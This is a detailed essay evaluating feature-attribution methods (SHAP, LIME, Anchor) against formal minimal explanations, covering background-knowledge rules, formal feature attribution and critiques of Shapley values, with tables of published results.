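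The complaint is stronger against a bare list of features, which the experiment tested, than against the scores themselves. In the animal model, the pit viper and the toad share Anchor's explanation, but SHAP would credit the pit viper's reptile score to its venom and the toad's amphibian score to its missing tail. A user who saw those explanations would have no reason to confuse the two. But they would still learn nothing about the stingray, and would get it wrong if they took "venomous" as the reason for calling something a reptile.

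Ignatiev also conjectures that methods that treat the model as a black box will unavoidably produce some incorrect explanations, because they can't capture all of the model's properties. This may be true of LIME and KernelSHAP, but it can't fully explain SHAP's errors, because TreeSHAP uses the trees' structure directly and computes its values exactly, yet would still give venom all the credit on the animal model. More access to the model doesn't help if the method doesn't compute the guarantee the user wants.

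In a 2026 conference talk, *Trustable Explainable AI*, Marques-Silva still argued that high-stakes uses of AI need explanations with guaranteed rigour. The experiment supports that view where people would treat the top features as a rule, but it didn't test how well the scores measure influence.

Ignatiev qualifies the guarantee by noting that the solver can leave irrelevant parts of the feature space out of its search.

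## Three model types and the effect of excluding impossible inputs

In the five-dataset test, a single counterexample made an explanation incorrect, even if the counterexample described a person who could not exist. Yu and colleagues ran a similar test in 2022 with rules that exclude many of these impossible inputs, using 24 datasets and three types of model. SHAP did much better than LIME on every type of model, with and without the rules. With the rules, 92% to 95% of SHAP's explanations were correct on average, compared with 31% to 61% of LIME's. Most of the correct explanations from each method were still longer than necessary.

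### The unmarried husband

The Adult dataset has one column for a person's marital status and another for their relationship to the family. The feature space contains every combination of the two, including impossible ones such as a husband who has never married.

One of Yu and colleagues' example models predicts a high income for anyone who is both married and a husband, as long as they didn't drop out of school and don't work in a service job. For a married husband who finished high school and works in sales, an explanation that names only his education, occupation and relationship is incorrect, because an unmarried husband with the same education and job would get the opposite prediction. A correct explanation also has to say that he is married.

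This objection to the earlier results is fair, since some of the explanations Ignatiev counted as incorrect may have failed only on impossible inputs like this one. The remedy is to add background knowledge that excludes such inputs.

Write φ(z) for the statement that input z obeys all the known rules about the data. A set of features E is then a valid explanation of the prediction for x if

$$\forall z\in F:\quad\Bigl(\bigwedge_{i\in E} z_i=x_i\Bigr)\wedge\varphi(z)\;\rightarrow\; f(z)=f(x)$$

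The only new part is φ(z), which means that a counterexample now has to obey the rules as well.

A second example from the paper shows the effect. The model has three rules and uses the first one that applies:

1. If the person is married, predict $50,000 or more.
2. Otherwise, if the person is male and not a husband, predict less than $50,000.
3. Otherwise, predict $50,000 or more.

The person is a separated man who doesn't live in a family, so the second rule gives him the lower prediction. The only minimal explanation is his status, relationship and sex. Without status in the explanation, the solver finds a married man living outside a family, who gets the higher prediction under the first rule.

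Now suppose the background knowledge includes the rule that men living outside a family are always separated. This excludes the solver's counterexample, and status becomes unnecessary. The last column shows what happens if we also add the rule that husbands are married:

| Set of features | No background knowledge | Men outside a family are separated | The same, and husbands are married |
|---|---|---|---|
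| {status, relationship, sex} | Minimal | Redundant | Redundant |
| {relationship, sex} | Incorrect | Minimal | Minimal |
| {status, sex} | Incorrect | Incorrect | Minimal |
| {status, relationship} | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |

A new rule can only remove inputs, so it can never make a valid explanation incorrect, but it can make an incorrect explanation valid or a minimal one redundant. Adding the rules therefore could not lower the share of valid explanations, and the experiment could only show how much that share rose for each method.

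### Finding the rules in the data

Yu and colleagues extracted the rules automatically because writing them by hand for 24 datasets would take a long time. Their program deletes the outcome column, picks a feature such as marital status, and treats one of its values, such as "married", as the thing to predict. A solver then lists the shortest if-then rules that lead to that value with no exceptions in the data. The program repeats this for every value of every feature.

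Many of these rules are equivalent. For example, "married men are husbands" and "men who are not husbands are not married" exclude the same people, so the program keeps only one. For the tests of explanations, Yu and colleagues also left out rules with more than five conditions. That left an average of 1,964 rules per dataset, and extraction took less than 30 seconds for 59 of the 62 dataset versions.

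The researchers divided numeric features, such as age, into four, five or six intervals, which produced 62 versions of the datasets. The totals are consistent with 19 datasets having three versions each and five having only one. The averages below are therefore based on fewer than 62 independent datasets.

### The models and the test

Yu and colleagues trained three types of model on 80% of each dataset:

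- **Decision lists** check if-then rules in order and use the first one that applies, like the three-rule model above.
- **Boosted trees** had 25 trees per class here, half as many as in the 2019 test, with the same maximum depth of 3.
- **Binarized neural networks** pass the input through layers of simple units. Even the largest configuration had only 64 units in its widest hidden layer.

The average accuracy on the remaining 20% was about 76% for the decision lists and boosted trees and 80% for the neural networks.

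The researchers turned each attribution into a set of features by keeping every feature whose score had the sign that supports the prediction. This rule made both methods' explanations redundant for the lender.

The same rule can drop a feature that is needed to guarantee the decision. Suppose another lender gives 0, 4 or 10 points for income and 0 or 2 points for savings, and approves anyone with at least 5 points. An applicant with 4 points for income and 2 for savings is approved with 6. If all the values are equally likely, the average is 4.67 points for income and 1 for savings. SHAP, applied to the total, gives income a score of −0.67 and savings a score of +1. The conversion rule keeps only savings, but someone with the same savings and no points for income would be rejected. The explanation is therefore incorrect, even though the SHAP scores are exact. Income scores negative because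 it is below average, but it still has to stay fixed because a lower value would change the decision.

"Correct" has a broader meaning here than in Ignatiev's table. It covers every valid explanation, including redundant ones, as well as sets of features that answer a "why not" question, which asks what would have to change for the model to give a different prediction. A set answers this question if the prediction can change when its features vary and all the others stay fixed. Without background knowledge, status alone is an answer for the separated man, because the model would predict a high income if he were married. With both background rules in the table, status alone no longer works, because he would have to become married and a husband at the same time.

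Accepting either kind of answer could make the test very easy to pass. In the original lender example, neither {a} nor {b,c} guarantees approval, but changing the features in either set can turn approval into rejection, so both sets would count as answers to "why not". A set fails both tests only if the features outside it guarantee the prediction on their own.

The published scores suggest that few explanations passed in this way. LIME scored only 6% on decision lists, and the features it left out are unlikely to have guaranteed the prediction in the other 94% of cases. On the four datasets that the paper describes in detail, changing a single feature was nearly always enough to change a decision list's prediction. The table below therefore probably measures validity almost entirely, though the paper doesn't give separate figures for the two kinds of answer.

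### SHAP leads on all three models

These are the average percentages of correct explanations:

| Method | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without background knowledge** | | | |
| LIME | 6.1% | 38.3% | 8.2% |
| SHAP | 49.5% | 72.9% | 58.9% |
| Anchor | 24.0% | 13.9% | 6.6% |
| **With background knowledge** | | | |
| LIME | 31.1% | 60.6% | 47.9% |
| SHAP | 91.7% | 93.8% | 95.0% |
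| Anchor | 73.9% | 73.0% | 70.1% |

SHAP's share of valid explanations is 35 to 51 percentage points higher than LIME's without background knowledge and 33 to 61 points higher with it. The two methods were much closer in the five-dataset test, where LIME did better on the largest dataset. On boosted trees, LIME's share is similar to its average in that test (38% versus 33%), while SHAP's is well above its average (73% versus 41%).

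LIME is ahead of Anchor on boosted trees and slightly ahead on neural networks when impossible inputs, such as unmarried husbands, are counted. When background knowledge excludes them, Anchor is ahead on all three model types, by 12 to 43 points.

Because background knowledge can't invalidate a valid explanation, the two halves of the table also show how many of each method's failures depended on excluded inputs. These are the shares of failures that disappeared, calculated from the averages on the assumption that the table measures validity:

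| Method | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 27% | 36% | 43% |
| SHAP | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Anchor | 66% | 69% | 68% |

Most of SHAP's failures were on inputs that the rules exclude, while most of LIME's were not. The objection about impossible inputs is therefore a good defence of SHAP, at least if the rules are true, but a much weaker defence of LIME.

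The paper's plots for individual datasets show similar results. With background knowledge, SHAP's explanations were correct more than 80% of the time on the vast majority of datasets, compared with about 60% for Anchor and 40% for LIME. None of the three methods reached 100% on most datasets.

### Longer explanations are easier to get right

A method that listed every feature would score 100% on this test, so SHAP's lead is hard to interpret without knowing how many features each method listed. The conversion rule doesn't fix the length of an explanation, which depends on how many scores have the right sign. SHAP may have been better at finding the features that matter, or it may have given more features a supporting score. Yu and colleagues plot the lengths of the correct explanations but don't report the averages.

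The researchers used the solver to remove unnecessary features from each correct SHAP, LIME or Anchor explanation, then compared the lengths before and after. The plots show that the vast majority could be shortened, often by a lot. The paper doesn't give the percentage for each method, so it doesn't show whether SHAP or LIME explanations are more redundant.

Background knowledge made the difference in length larger. Neither SHAP nor LIME uses the rules, so their lists of features stay the same, while the minimal explanations get shorter. For any minimal explanation found without the rules, the same features, or some of them, form a minimal explanation with the rules. Here are the average sizes of the smallest explanations before and after adding the rules, for four familiar datasets with numeric features in six intervals:

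| Dataset | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 7.5 → 3.7 | 5.0 → 2.8 | 7.5 → 3.0 |
| compas | 5.7 → 3.7 | 3.9 → 3.1 | 4.4 → 2.8 |
| lending | 5.3 → 4.3 | 2.0 → 1.8 | 4.4 → 2.5 |
| recidivism | 9.5 → 5.6 | 6.0 → 4.0 | 7.0 → 4.0 |

Some individual explanations shrank much more, including one kind of case on neural networks that went from 17 features to 2. Suppose SHAP lists eight features for someone in the adult dataset, and the list is valid both with and without the rules that exclude impossible inputs. Going by the averages for neural networks, about half a feature in that list would be unnecessary without the rules, compared with about five with them.

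Rules that exclude impossible inputs make SHAP and LIME explanations look both more correct and more redundant. The gain in correctness is worth the added redundancy for a user who needs a guarantee, because a redundant explanation still holds. But much of the feature list would mislead a user who wants to know which features are necessary for the prediction.

### Did SHAP use the same algorithm each time?

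The average time for one explanation differs enormously between the models:

| Method | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 3.8 s | 0.098 s | 15.6 s |
| SHAP | 42.6 s | 0.006 s | 183 s |
| Anchor | 3.8 s | 0.35 s | 11.4 s |
| Solver, minimal explanation without rules | 0.002 s | 0.08 s | 0.2 s |

SHAP takes about 11 or 12 times as long as LIME on decision lists and neural networks, but it is 16 times faster than LIME on boosted trees. The most likely explanation is that the software used TreeSHAP on the boosted trees and KernelSHAP, or another general-purpose algorithm, on the others. Differences in model speed can't explain the reversal, because a slow model would slow down both methods.

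The 6-millisecond runtime on boosted trees fits TreeSHAP well. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017) gives TreeSHAP's complexity as O(TLD²), so 25 trees with eight leaves each and a depth of 3 need only about 1,800 basic steps per class. TreeSHAP works only on trees, so it can't have produced the results for neural networks.

Yu and colleagues released their code and logs, but in the paper they say only that they ran SHAP in its default configuration. They don't name the algorithm there, so identifying it remains an inference from the running times.

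If the inference is right, the SHAP row in the correctness table combines two algorithms. SHAP's higher score on boosted trees than on decision lists could then come from the algorithm, the model or both. But its lead over LIME can't depend on TreeSHAP alone, because SHAP also leads on the other two models, and TreeSHAP can't have produced the scores for one of them and probably didn't for the other. SHAP's lead is smallest on boosted trees, where the Shapley values would have been exact.

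The table also weakens the common argument that SHAP is more practical. On these neural networks, SHAP took three minutes per explanation and the solver took a fifth of a second, and only the solver's explanations are guaranteed to be correct. However, the networks were tiny, and the solver works only if the whole model is expressed in logical form.

### Never seen is not the same as impossible

The mined rules describe combinations that don't occur in the data. Some of these are impossible, like an unmarried husband, and others are just rare. The rule that men outside a family are always separated is a good example, because plenty of men live alone without ever having married. In the six sample records that Yu and colleagues print, only one man lives outside a family, and he is the man whose prediction they explain. (A weaker rule, that such men are not married, would have been enough to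 remove status from his explanation.)

Yu and colleagues extracted the rules from four-fifths of the data and tested them on the rest. They define a rule's accuracy as the share of unseen records that don't break it. Accuracy averaged 99.1% and was at least 94% for every dataset.

Even a bad rule can have an accuracy that high, because a record can't break a rule that doesn't apply to it. A rule about 1% of people would score at least 99% even if it were wrong about all of them. There are also many rules, and breaking any one of them is enough to exclude an input. In a dataset with 1,964 rules and an average accuracy of 99.1%, an unseen record would break about 18 rules on average. This suggests that the rules exclude some real people, but it doesn't show how many, because the violations could be concentrated in a few odd records.

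False rules favour the methods under test, because an incorrect explanation passes if a rule excludes a possible person who would have been a counterexample. If the record being explained breaks a rule, an explanation that fixes the offending values automatically counts as valid, because no permitted input matches it and so no counterexample can exist. Yu and colleagues' theorems assume that the explained record obeys the rules, but rules that hold for one set of records may not hold for new ones.

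The true share of valid explanations probably lies between the two halves of the correctness table. Without background knowledge, the test includes impossible people and is too strict. With it, the test leaves out some possible people and is probably too lenient. The limit of five conditions per rule slightly offsets this leniency, because it leaves out some rules that may be true. When the researchers removed the limit on the recidivism dataset, between 26% and 29% of the rules that helped to shorten explanations had more than five conditions. SHAP still scores higher than LIME on neural networks, decision lists and boosted trees, because its lower score is above LIME's upper one on all three. On boosted trees, SHAP's lower score is 73% and LIME's upper score is 61%.

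Yu and colleagues offer two safeguards. Users can test the rules on held-out records and discard those that fail too often. A second procedure identifies which rules an explanation relied on. It removes the rules one at a time, checks whether the explanation is still valid, and puts back any rule that is necessary. For the separated man, it would return the rule about men outside families, which a reader could then reject.

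### Explanations that name the wrong feature

Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, show that even when the rules are true, an explanation can be valid and minimal under the modified condition while naming a feature that the model never uses. Their example is abstract, but the same thing happens with a rule they use elsewhere, that only women can be pregnant. Suppose a model checks only whether a patient is pregnant. If the patient is a man, his sex guarantees that he isn't pregnant and therefore guarantees the prediction. "Because he is a man" is then a minimal explanation, even though the model doesn't use sex.

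In an example from Yu and colleagues, a model outputs 1 if at least two of the features a, b and c are 1, and the input is (1,1,0). The background knowledge includes the rule that a and b are both 1 whenever c is 0. Given this rule, c = 0 is a minimal explanation of the output, even though it counts against that output in the model's formula. With coin-flip filling, SHAP would give c a negative score, and the conversion rule would leave c out of the explanation.

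A valid explanation under background knowledge therefore describes the model and the data together. The conditional version of SHAP does too, since it gave the lender's collateral as much credit as income when the two always matched. This may be acceptable to someone who wants to predict the model's decisions on real applicants. An auditor who wants to know whether a model uses sex or race needs the stricter test, because background knowledge can make an explanation include features the model doesn't use and omit ones it does.

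Cooper and Amgoud propose choosing explanations that cover as many permitted inputs as possible. In the pregnancy example, "not pregnant" covers all men and also the women who aren't pregnant, so it replaces "man". Finding such explanations takes much more computation, though using a sample of inputs reduces the amount. Nobody appears to have scored SHAP and LIME against this definition.

### Numbers in intervals

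The results also apply only to models whose numeric features were divided into four to six intervals. An explanation that includes a person's age fixes only an interval, such as 40 to 50, and the model can't distinguish between ages within it. A model trained on exact ages could change its prediction at any age, so the solver would have many more possible counterexamples when age is free to vary.

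Dividing numeric features into intervals also affects the rules that exclude impossible inputs. When each feature has only a few possible values, a dataset can cover a good share of the combinations, so a combination's absence is some evidence that it can't occur. If the model used exact ages and incomes instead, almost every combination would be missing, including ordinary ones. Rules extracted in the same way would then exclude far too many inputs, so the high scores with background knowledge may not carry over to models that use raw numbers.

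*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) still cites the approach as the extension that extracts background knowledge from data, but its experiments compare methods for answering "what would need to change" questions and don't test SHAP or LIME again.

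## Comparing the scores with how often a feature appears in minimal explanations

The solver tests reduced each SHAP or LIME explanation to a set of features and ignored the size of the scores. In a 2023 paper, Yu and colleagues compared the scores themselves with a logical measure of a feature's importance, which is the share of a prediction's minimal explanations that include the feature. On tabular data, neither method came close to this measure, and the two performed similarly. On images, SHAP came much closer than LIME. A poor match may not be a fault, because exact Shapley values don't match the measure either.

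### Counting minimal explanations

Yu and colleagues call their measure formal feature attribution, or FFA. If 𝒜(x) is the set of all minimal explanations of the prediction for x, the FFA of feature i is

$$\mathrm{FFA}_i(x)=\frac{|\{E\in\mathcal{A}(x):\,i\in E\}|}{|\mathcal{A}(x)|}$$

A feature's frequency is the fraction of minimal explanations that include it, from 0 for none to 1 for all. The lender's approval has two minimal explanations, {income, collateral} and {income, guarantor}, so income gets 1, and collateral and the guarantor get 0.5 each. SHAP and LIME rank these features in the same order.

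The small Adult model with three trees gives a different result. Education appears in both minimal explanations of the low-income prediction, so it gets 1. Hours and marital status get 0.5, and occupation, relationship and sex get 0. SHAP and LIME both gave credit to relationship and did not rank education highest. SHAP can credit relationship because a feature can earn credit just for moving the sum of the trees' outputs, which is −0.4073 for this person. A feature enters a minimal explanation only if it helps to guarantee that the sum stays below zero.

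FFA requires every minimal explanation, but the procedure that drops features one at a time finds only one. Yu and colleagues therefore search for minimal explanations together with minimal answers to the "why not" question, which are the smallest sets of features whose change can flip the prediction. A minimal explanation has to share a feature with each of these sets, or all the features in one of them would be free to change. For the lender, the search could go like this:

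1. Try changing nothing. The approval stands, so the solver shrinks the full set {a,b,c} to a minimal explanation, say {a,b}.
2. Try changing a, which belongs to {a,b}. The approval flips, so {a} is a "why not" answer.
3. Try changing b alone. The approval stands, so the other two features, {a,c}, must contain a minimal explanation. In this case they are one.
4. Try changing b and c, which between them overlap both explanations. The approval flips, so {b,c} is another "why not" answer.
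5. No untried set overlaps both explanations without containing a known "why not" answer, so the search is complete.

On the tabular datasets, the average number of minimal explanations per prediction ranged from 1.4 to 33.3, and finding them took less than two seconds. But pictures of the digits 1 and 3 with only 100 pixels had about 15,800 minimal explanations per image, and the search took about four hours. Users can stop the search early and calculate an approximate FFA from the explanations found so far.

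### Is FFA the right yardstick?

Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023) independently arrived at the same measure in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, but they use the count instead of the share. They call it the Holler-Packel index, after a measure of voting power. In one of their examples, a bank approves a loan if the applicant is over 20 and wants it for education, or has a credit score above 700, or has more than $50,000 in the bank. If an applicant qualifies in all three ways, the approval has three minimal explanations: age with purpose, credit score, and bank balance. All four features get an FFA of 1/3, although age, unlike a good credit score, isn't enough to secure the loan by itself.

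Both papers also define a weighted version, in which each explanation counts in inverse proportion to its size. Credit score and bank balance then stay at 1/3, and age and purpose fall to 1/6. But weighting doesn't always help. Suppose a bank approves applicants who have either a high credit score or any two of four minor qualifications, and an applicant has all five. There are seven minimal explanations, the credit score alone and six pairs of minor qualifications. The credit score gets 1/7 with or without weighting, while each minor qualification gets 3/7 without it and 3/14 with it. The credit score therefore ranks last in both versions, even though it is the only feature that can secure the loan by itself.

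A third measure from Biradar and colleagues, the responsibility index, depends only on the smallest explanation that contains a feature. It assigns 1 to the credit score and 0.5 to each minor qualification, which seems more sensible here. They prove that each of their three measures is the only one that satisfies its own list of desirable properties, much as Lundberg and Lee did for Shapley values. A uniqueness proof is therefore not enough to determine which measure SHAP and LIME ought to match.

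### The results on tabular data

Yu and colleagues used boosted trees of the same size as in their 2022 test of three model types, and explained every record in the held-out 20% of each of 11 tabular datasets. Because FFA can't be negative, they dropped the minus signs from the SHAP and LIME scores and rescaled the scores to between 0 and 1. They compared each list of scores with FFA in three ways.

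The error is the sum of the absolute differences over the features, so lower is better. The error depends on how the scores are rescaled, which the paper doesn't fully specify. For the lender, dividing each score by the largest gives an error of 0.64 for SHAP and 0.33 for LIME. Dividing by the total instead gives both an error of 1, so LIME's advantage disappears even though the attributions haven't changed.

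Kendall's tau compares two rankings pair by pair. With n features, C pairs in the same order in both rankings and D pairs in opposite orders,

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and unrelated ones average 0.

Rank-biased overlap, or RBO, gives more weight to the top of the ranking. It takes the share of features that two rankings have in common among their top d, and averages these shares with weights that shrink as d grows:

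$$\mathrm{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{d\ge 1}p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|A_d\cap B_d|}{d}$$

Here A_d and B_d are the top d features of each ranking, and p, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the weights shrink. If two rankings of four features differ only in the order of one neighbouring pair, tau is 0.67 whichever pair it is. With p = 0.5, RBO is 0.50 if that pair is the top two features and 0.96 if it is the bottom two.

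| Dataset (features) | Error: LIME | Error: SHAP | Tau: LIME | Tau: SHAP | RBO: LIME | RBO: SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult (12) | 4.48 | 4.47 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| appendicitis (7) | 2.25 | 2.01 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| australian (14) | 5.13 | 4.49 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| cars (8) | 1.53 | 1.40 | −0.11 | −0.10 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| compas (11) | 3.28 | 2.67 | −0.11 | −0.10 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
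| heart-statlog (13) | 4.48 | 3.71 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| hungarian (13) | 4.56 | 4.14 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| lending (9) | 1.39 | 1.44 | −0.36 | −0.39 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| liver-disorder (6) | 2.39 | 2.28 | −0.22 | −0.21 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| pima (8) | 2.72 | 3.00 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| recidivism (15) | 4.73 | 4.76 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

SHAP has a lower error and a higher RBO than LIME on eight of the 11 datasets, and a higher tau on seven, though four of those seven differences are only 0.01. Averaged over the datasets, tau is 0.00 for LIME and 0.02 for SHAP, and RBO is 0.56 for LIME and 0.57 for SHAP.

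Measured by tau, both methods do about as well as a random order. The RBO figures look better, partly because two random rankings of six features already share a third of their top two on average. RBO is 0.59 to 0.68 on the five datasets with fewer than ten features, and 0.39 to 0.59 on the other six.

Ties may also distort tau. When minimal explanations are few and short, most features tie at an FFA of zero, so their order is arbitrary. Lending had very short explanations in the 2019 test, and here it has the lowest tau of any dataset but a respectable RBO. The paper doesn't say how the researchers handled ties.

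One person from the compas data shows how far the scores can differ. He is under 25, African-American and has three prior offences, and the model predicts that he will reoffend. FFA and LIME both rank his not being Asian as the most important feature, while SHAP gives it very little weight. One kind of counterexample is enough to make a feature part of a minimal explanation, even if such people are rare. If few defendants in the records are Asian, knowing that he isn't Asian barely changes the average output, so SHAP gives the feature a low score. Each group also has its own yes/no column, so the feature space includes people marked as both African-American and Asian, and FFA doesn't exclude them.

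Yu and colleagues also tested logistic regression models that predict which software changes will introduce bugs, using 500 changes from each of two projects. Tau was 0.05 for LIME and 0.00 for SHAP on one project, and −0.08 and −0.13 on the other. Logistic regression only adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability, so it should be one of the easiest models for SHAP and LIME to explain. They match FFA no better here, so the complexity of boosted trees can't be the whole reason for the mismatch.

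### The results on images

The image test covered two pairs of handwritten digits and a set of chest X-rays for detecting pneumonia, with 15 images from each. Every pixel counted as a feature.

| Images | Error: LIME | Error: SHAP | Tau: LIME | Tau: SHAP | RBO: LIME | RBO: SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 3, 10×10 pixels | 11.50 | 10.07 | −0.15 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 1 or 7, 10×10 | 12.64 | 8.28 | −0.33 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.58 |
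| X-rays, 10×10 | 17.32 | 17.90 | −0.02 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| 1 or 3, 28×28 | 49.66 | 22.77 | −0.80 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| 1 or 7, 28×28 | 55.10 | 24.92 | −0.79 | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| X-rays, 28×28 | 62.94 | 31.55 | −0.66 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.23 |

SHAP does clearly better than LIME on both rank measures for all six sets. LIME does better on only one result in the table, the error on the small X-rays, and the difference is slight.

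LIME's tau of −0.80 is strange. Scores unrelated to the model would give a tau of about zero, so random noise can't explain a ranking that is almost reversed. Either LIME consistently gave higher scores to pixels that the minimal explanations leave out, or many pixels tied and the software happened to list them in opposite orders. In the second case, we could learn little about LIME from this figure.

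For the larger images, finding every minimal explanation took too long, so the reference was an approximate FFA from a two-hour search. After ten seconds, the search was closer to that reference than SHAP was on all three sets. This comparison favors the search, because the reference came from a longer run of the same procedure. The small images allow a fairer comparison because their FFA is exact. The ten-second search did better than SHAP there too, though on the digits 1 and 3 its tau was only 0.49, against 0.48 for SHAP.

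### Network attacks: a narrow lead for LIME

Jemaa, Rashid and Tahar (2025), in *Extending XReason*, compared SHAP and LIME with minimal explanations on CICIDS-2017, a dataset of normal and malicious network traffic. Their model used 18 features and was built with LightGBM, another program for boosted trees. For each record, they computed one minimal explanation and gave every feature in it rank 1 and every other feature rank 2.

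| Measure | LIME: average (range) | SHAP: average (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.18 (−0.70 to 0.72) | 0.14 (−0.28 to 0.59) |
| Kendall's tau | 0.15 (−0.59 to 0.60) | 0.11 (−0.24 to 0.49) |
| RBO | 0.37 | 0.39 |

(Spearman's correlation measures how closely the two sets of rank positions follow a straight line. Jemaa and colleagues don't give ranges for RBO.)

LIME leads by 0.04 on two measures, but SHAP leads by 0.02 on the third. LIME's Spearman correlations span a range of 1.42, about 35 times the gap between the averages. Averages over many records can be precise even when individual results vary widely, so a gap of 0.04 would probably not be due to chance if the comparison covered all 8,853 test records. But Jemaa and colleagues report neither the number of records compared nor a margin of error. When they ran LIME twice on the same records, its scores and rankings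 changed every time, whereas SHAP's never did. These gaps are too small to help anyone choose between the methods.

The reference ranking also makes both methods look worse than they are, because it has only two levels and a method that ranks 18 features from top to bottom can't match it perfectly. If the minimal explanation has four features and a method puts exactly those four on top, its Spearman correlation is 0.72 and its tau, adjusted for ties, is 0.60. Those are LIME's highest scores in the table, so its best ranking may have put exactly the right features on top.

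Using only one minimal explanation can also penalize a method unfairly. If the solver had returned {a,b} for the lender, a method that ranked the guarantor above the collateral would score lower, even though {a,c} is just as good. FFA avoids this by counting both explanations.

### Exact Shapley values can fail the test too

Poor approximation could explain some of SHAP's mismatch with FFA. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compared SHAP's ranking with the exact Shapley ranking on small decision trees with six to ten features. The two rankings agreed on only 3.5% of 3,200 inputs.

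Their main argument, however, is that the exact Shapley values are also misleading. They call a feature relevant if it appears in at least one minimal explanation and irrelevant otherwise. They show that an irrelevant feature can have a larger Shapley value than a relevant one.

One of their examples is equivalent to a model with four yes/no features, r, s, t and u. The model outputs 0 when r is 0 and exactly one of s, t and u is 1, and it outputs 1 otherwise. The input is all zeros, so the output is 1.

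The only minimal explanation is {s,t,u}. If those three stay at 0, the output is 1 whatever r is. If any of them is free, it could change to 1 by itself and turn the output to 0. So r is irrelevant. Its Shapley value, with every unknown feature equally likely to be 0 or 1, comes from these changes in the expected output:

| Features known among s, t, u | r unknown | r known to be 0 | Change from r |
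|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8125 | 0.625 | −0.1875 |
| One | 0.75 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Two | 0.75 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the features arrive in random order, r is equally likely to come first, second, third or last, so its Shapley value is the average of the last column, −0.17. The other three features get 0.12 each. Ranked by absolute value, r comes first even though it is irrelevant.

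LIME can do better or worse than SHAP on the same input, depending on its neighbourhood:

| Method | Score for r | Score for each of s, t and u |
|---|---|---|
| FFA | 0 | 1 |
| SHAP, exact | −0.17 | 0.12 |
| LIME, very small neighbourhood | 0 | 1 |
| LIME, all combinations weighted equally | −0.375 | −0.125 |

In a very small neighbourhood, LIME uses only inputs with one feature changed, and changing r alone does not affect the output. With equal weights, LIME gives r the largest score and gives negative scores to the three features that guarantee the output.

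Huang and Marques-Silva checked all 65,536 functions of four yes/no features. For 62% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one on at least one input. Each function has 16 inputs, and the share of all inputs with this fault was 10%. The share was often higher for decision trees trained on six small datasets, ranging from 3% to 59% of inputs. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) reports the same fault in 17% and 20% of inputs for two decision trees from other researchers' publications.

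### One error or two questions?

As with the pit viper, a defender of SHAP can reply that it measures a feature's average contribution, not its role in sufficient sets. In the four-feature example, changing r to 1 would by itself guarantee an output of 1. Its current value of 0 makes that output less likely, so SHAP correctly gives it a negative score. FFA gives r a score of 0 because the output doesn't depend on r while s, t and u keep their current values.

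These counts rank features by absolute value, as Yu and colleagues did in their comparison with FFA, so they ignore the minus sign. If we instead keep only the features with positive scores, as in the 2022 test with background knowledge, SHAP returns {s,t,u}, which is exactly the minimal explanation.

A similar case occurs in one of the published trees, which diagnoses a disease from symptoms. The tree gives a positive diagnosis to a patient without petechiae, small spots of bleeding under the skin. Their absence is logically irrelevant but has a Shapley value of −0.14, larger in magnitude than the 0.04 for each of two relevant features. A doctor would probably want to know that a missing symptom counted against the diagnosis, so it is hard to call this score an error.

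Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate the reply that the two measures are different. They answer that an irrelevant feature should have no importance, and support this with the fact that no minimal change that flips the prediction includes one. But these changes are the "why not" answers from the FFA search, and together they always involve exactly the same features as the minimal explanations. They are therefore not independent evidence, and someone who doubts that minimal explanations are the right test of importance has no reason to be persuaded by them.

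*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) reviews how the critics extended their argument to models that predict numbers, and it gives a stronger example. A model has two yes/no features, g and h. It outputs 1 whenever g is 1. When g is 0, it outputs 1.5 if h is 1 and −0.5 if h is 0. The output for the input (1,1) is 1, and the average output over all four inputs is 0.75.

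If h is unknown, learning that g is 1 raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1. If h is known, learning g lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1. The two changes cancel, so g gets a Shapley value of 0 and h gets 0.25. Yet changing h has no effect as long as g stays at 1. Keeping the scores' signs doesn't help here, and a user who sees these scores is likely to look at the wrong feature. The scores are correct as averages but a poor guide to what would change this output. The same problem occurs in models whose output varies smoothly, so it isn't confined to yes/no features.

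Published defences of SHAP don't necessarily address this argument. Létoffé and colleagues quote one that acknowledges SHAP's limitations but cites its extensive use, its part in discoveries published in leading journals, and the original paper's more than 34,000 citations. Usefulness matters, but these points don't explain why a feature like g should get a score of zero. An earlier version of the critique, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), includes a note that it was rejected by NeurIPS, the conference that published the original SHAP paper.

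Létoffé and colleagues define a score as misleading if it gives credit to an irrelevant feature or none to a relevant one. SHAP often misleads by that definition, but the definition rests on the disputed assumption that scores should reflect relevance. They also say that the most significant conclusions other researchers have drawn with SHAP need reassessing. That seems fair for any studies that took a zero score to mean that a feature made no difference, but too broad for studies that used SHAP to measure average influence.

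### Keeping Shapley values and changing what they divide

In *The Explanation Game* (2025), the critics now blame v, the function that gives the expected output when only some features are known, rather than Shapley's formula. Létoffé and colleagues replace v with a function that is 1 if the known features form a valid explanation and 0 if they don't. They keep Shapley's formula for dividing the credit.

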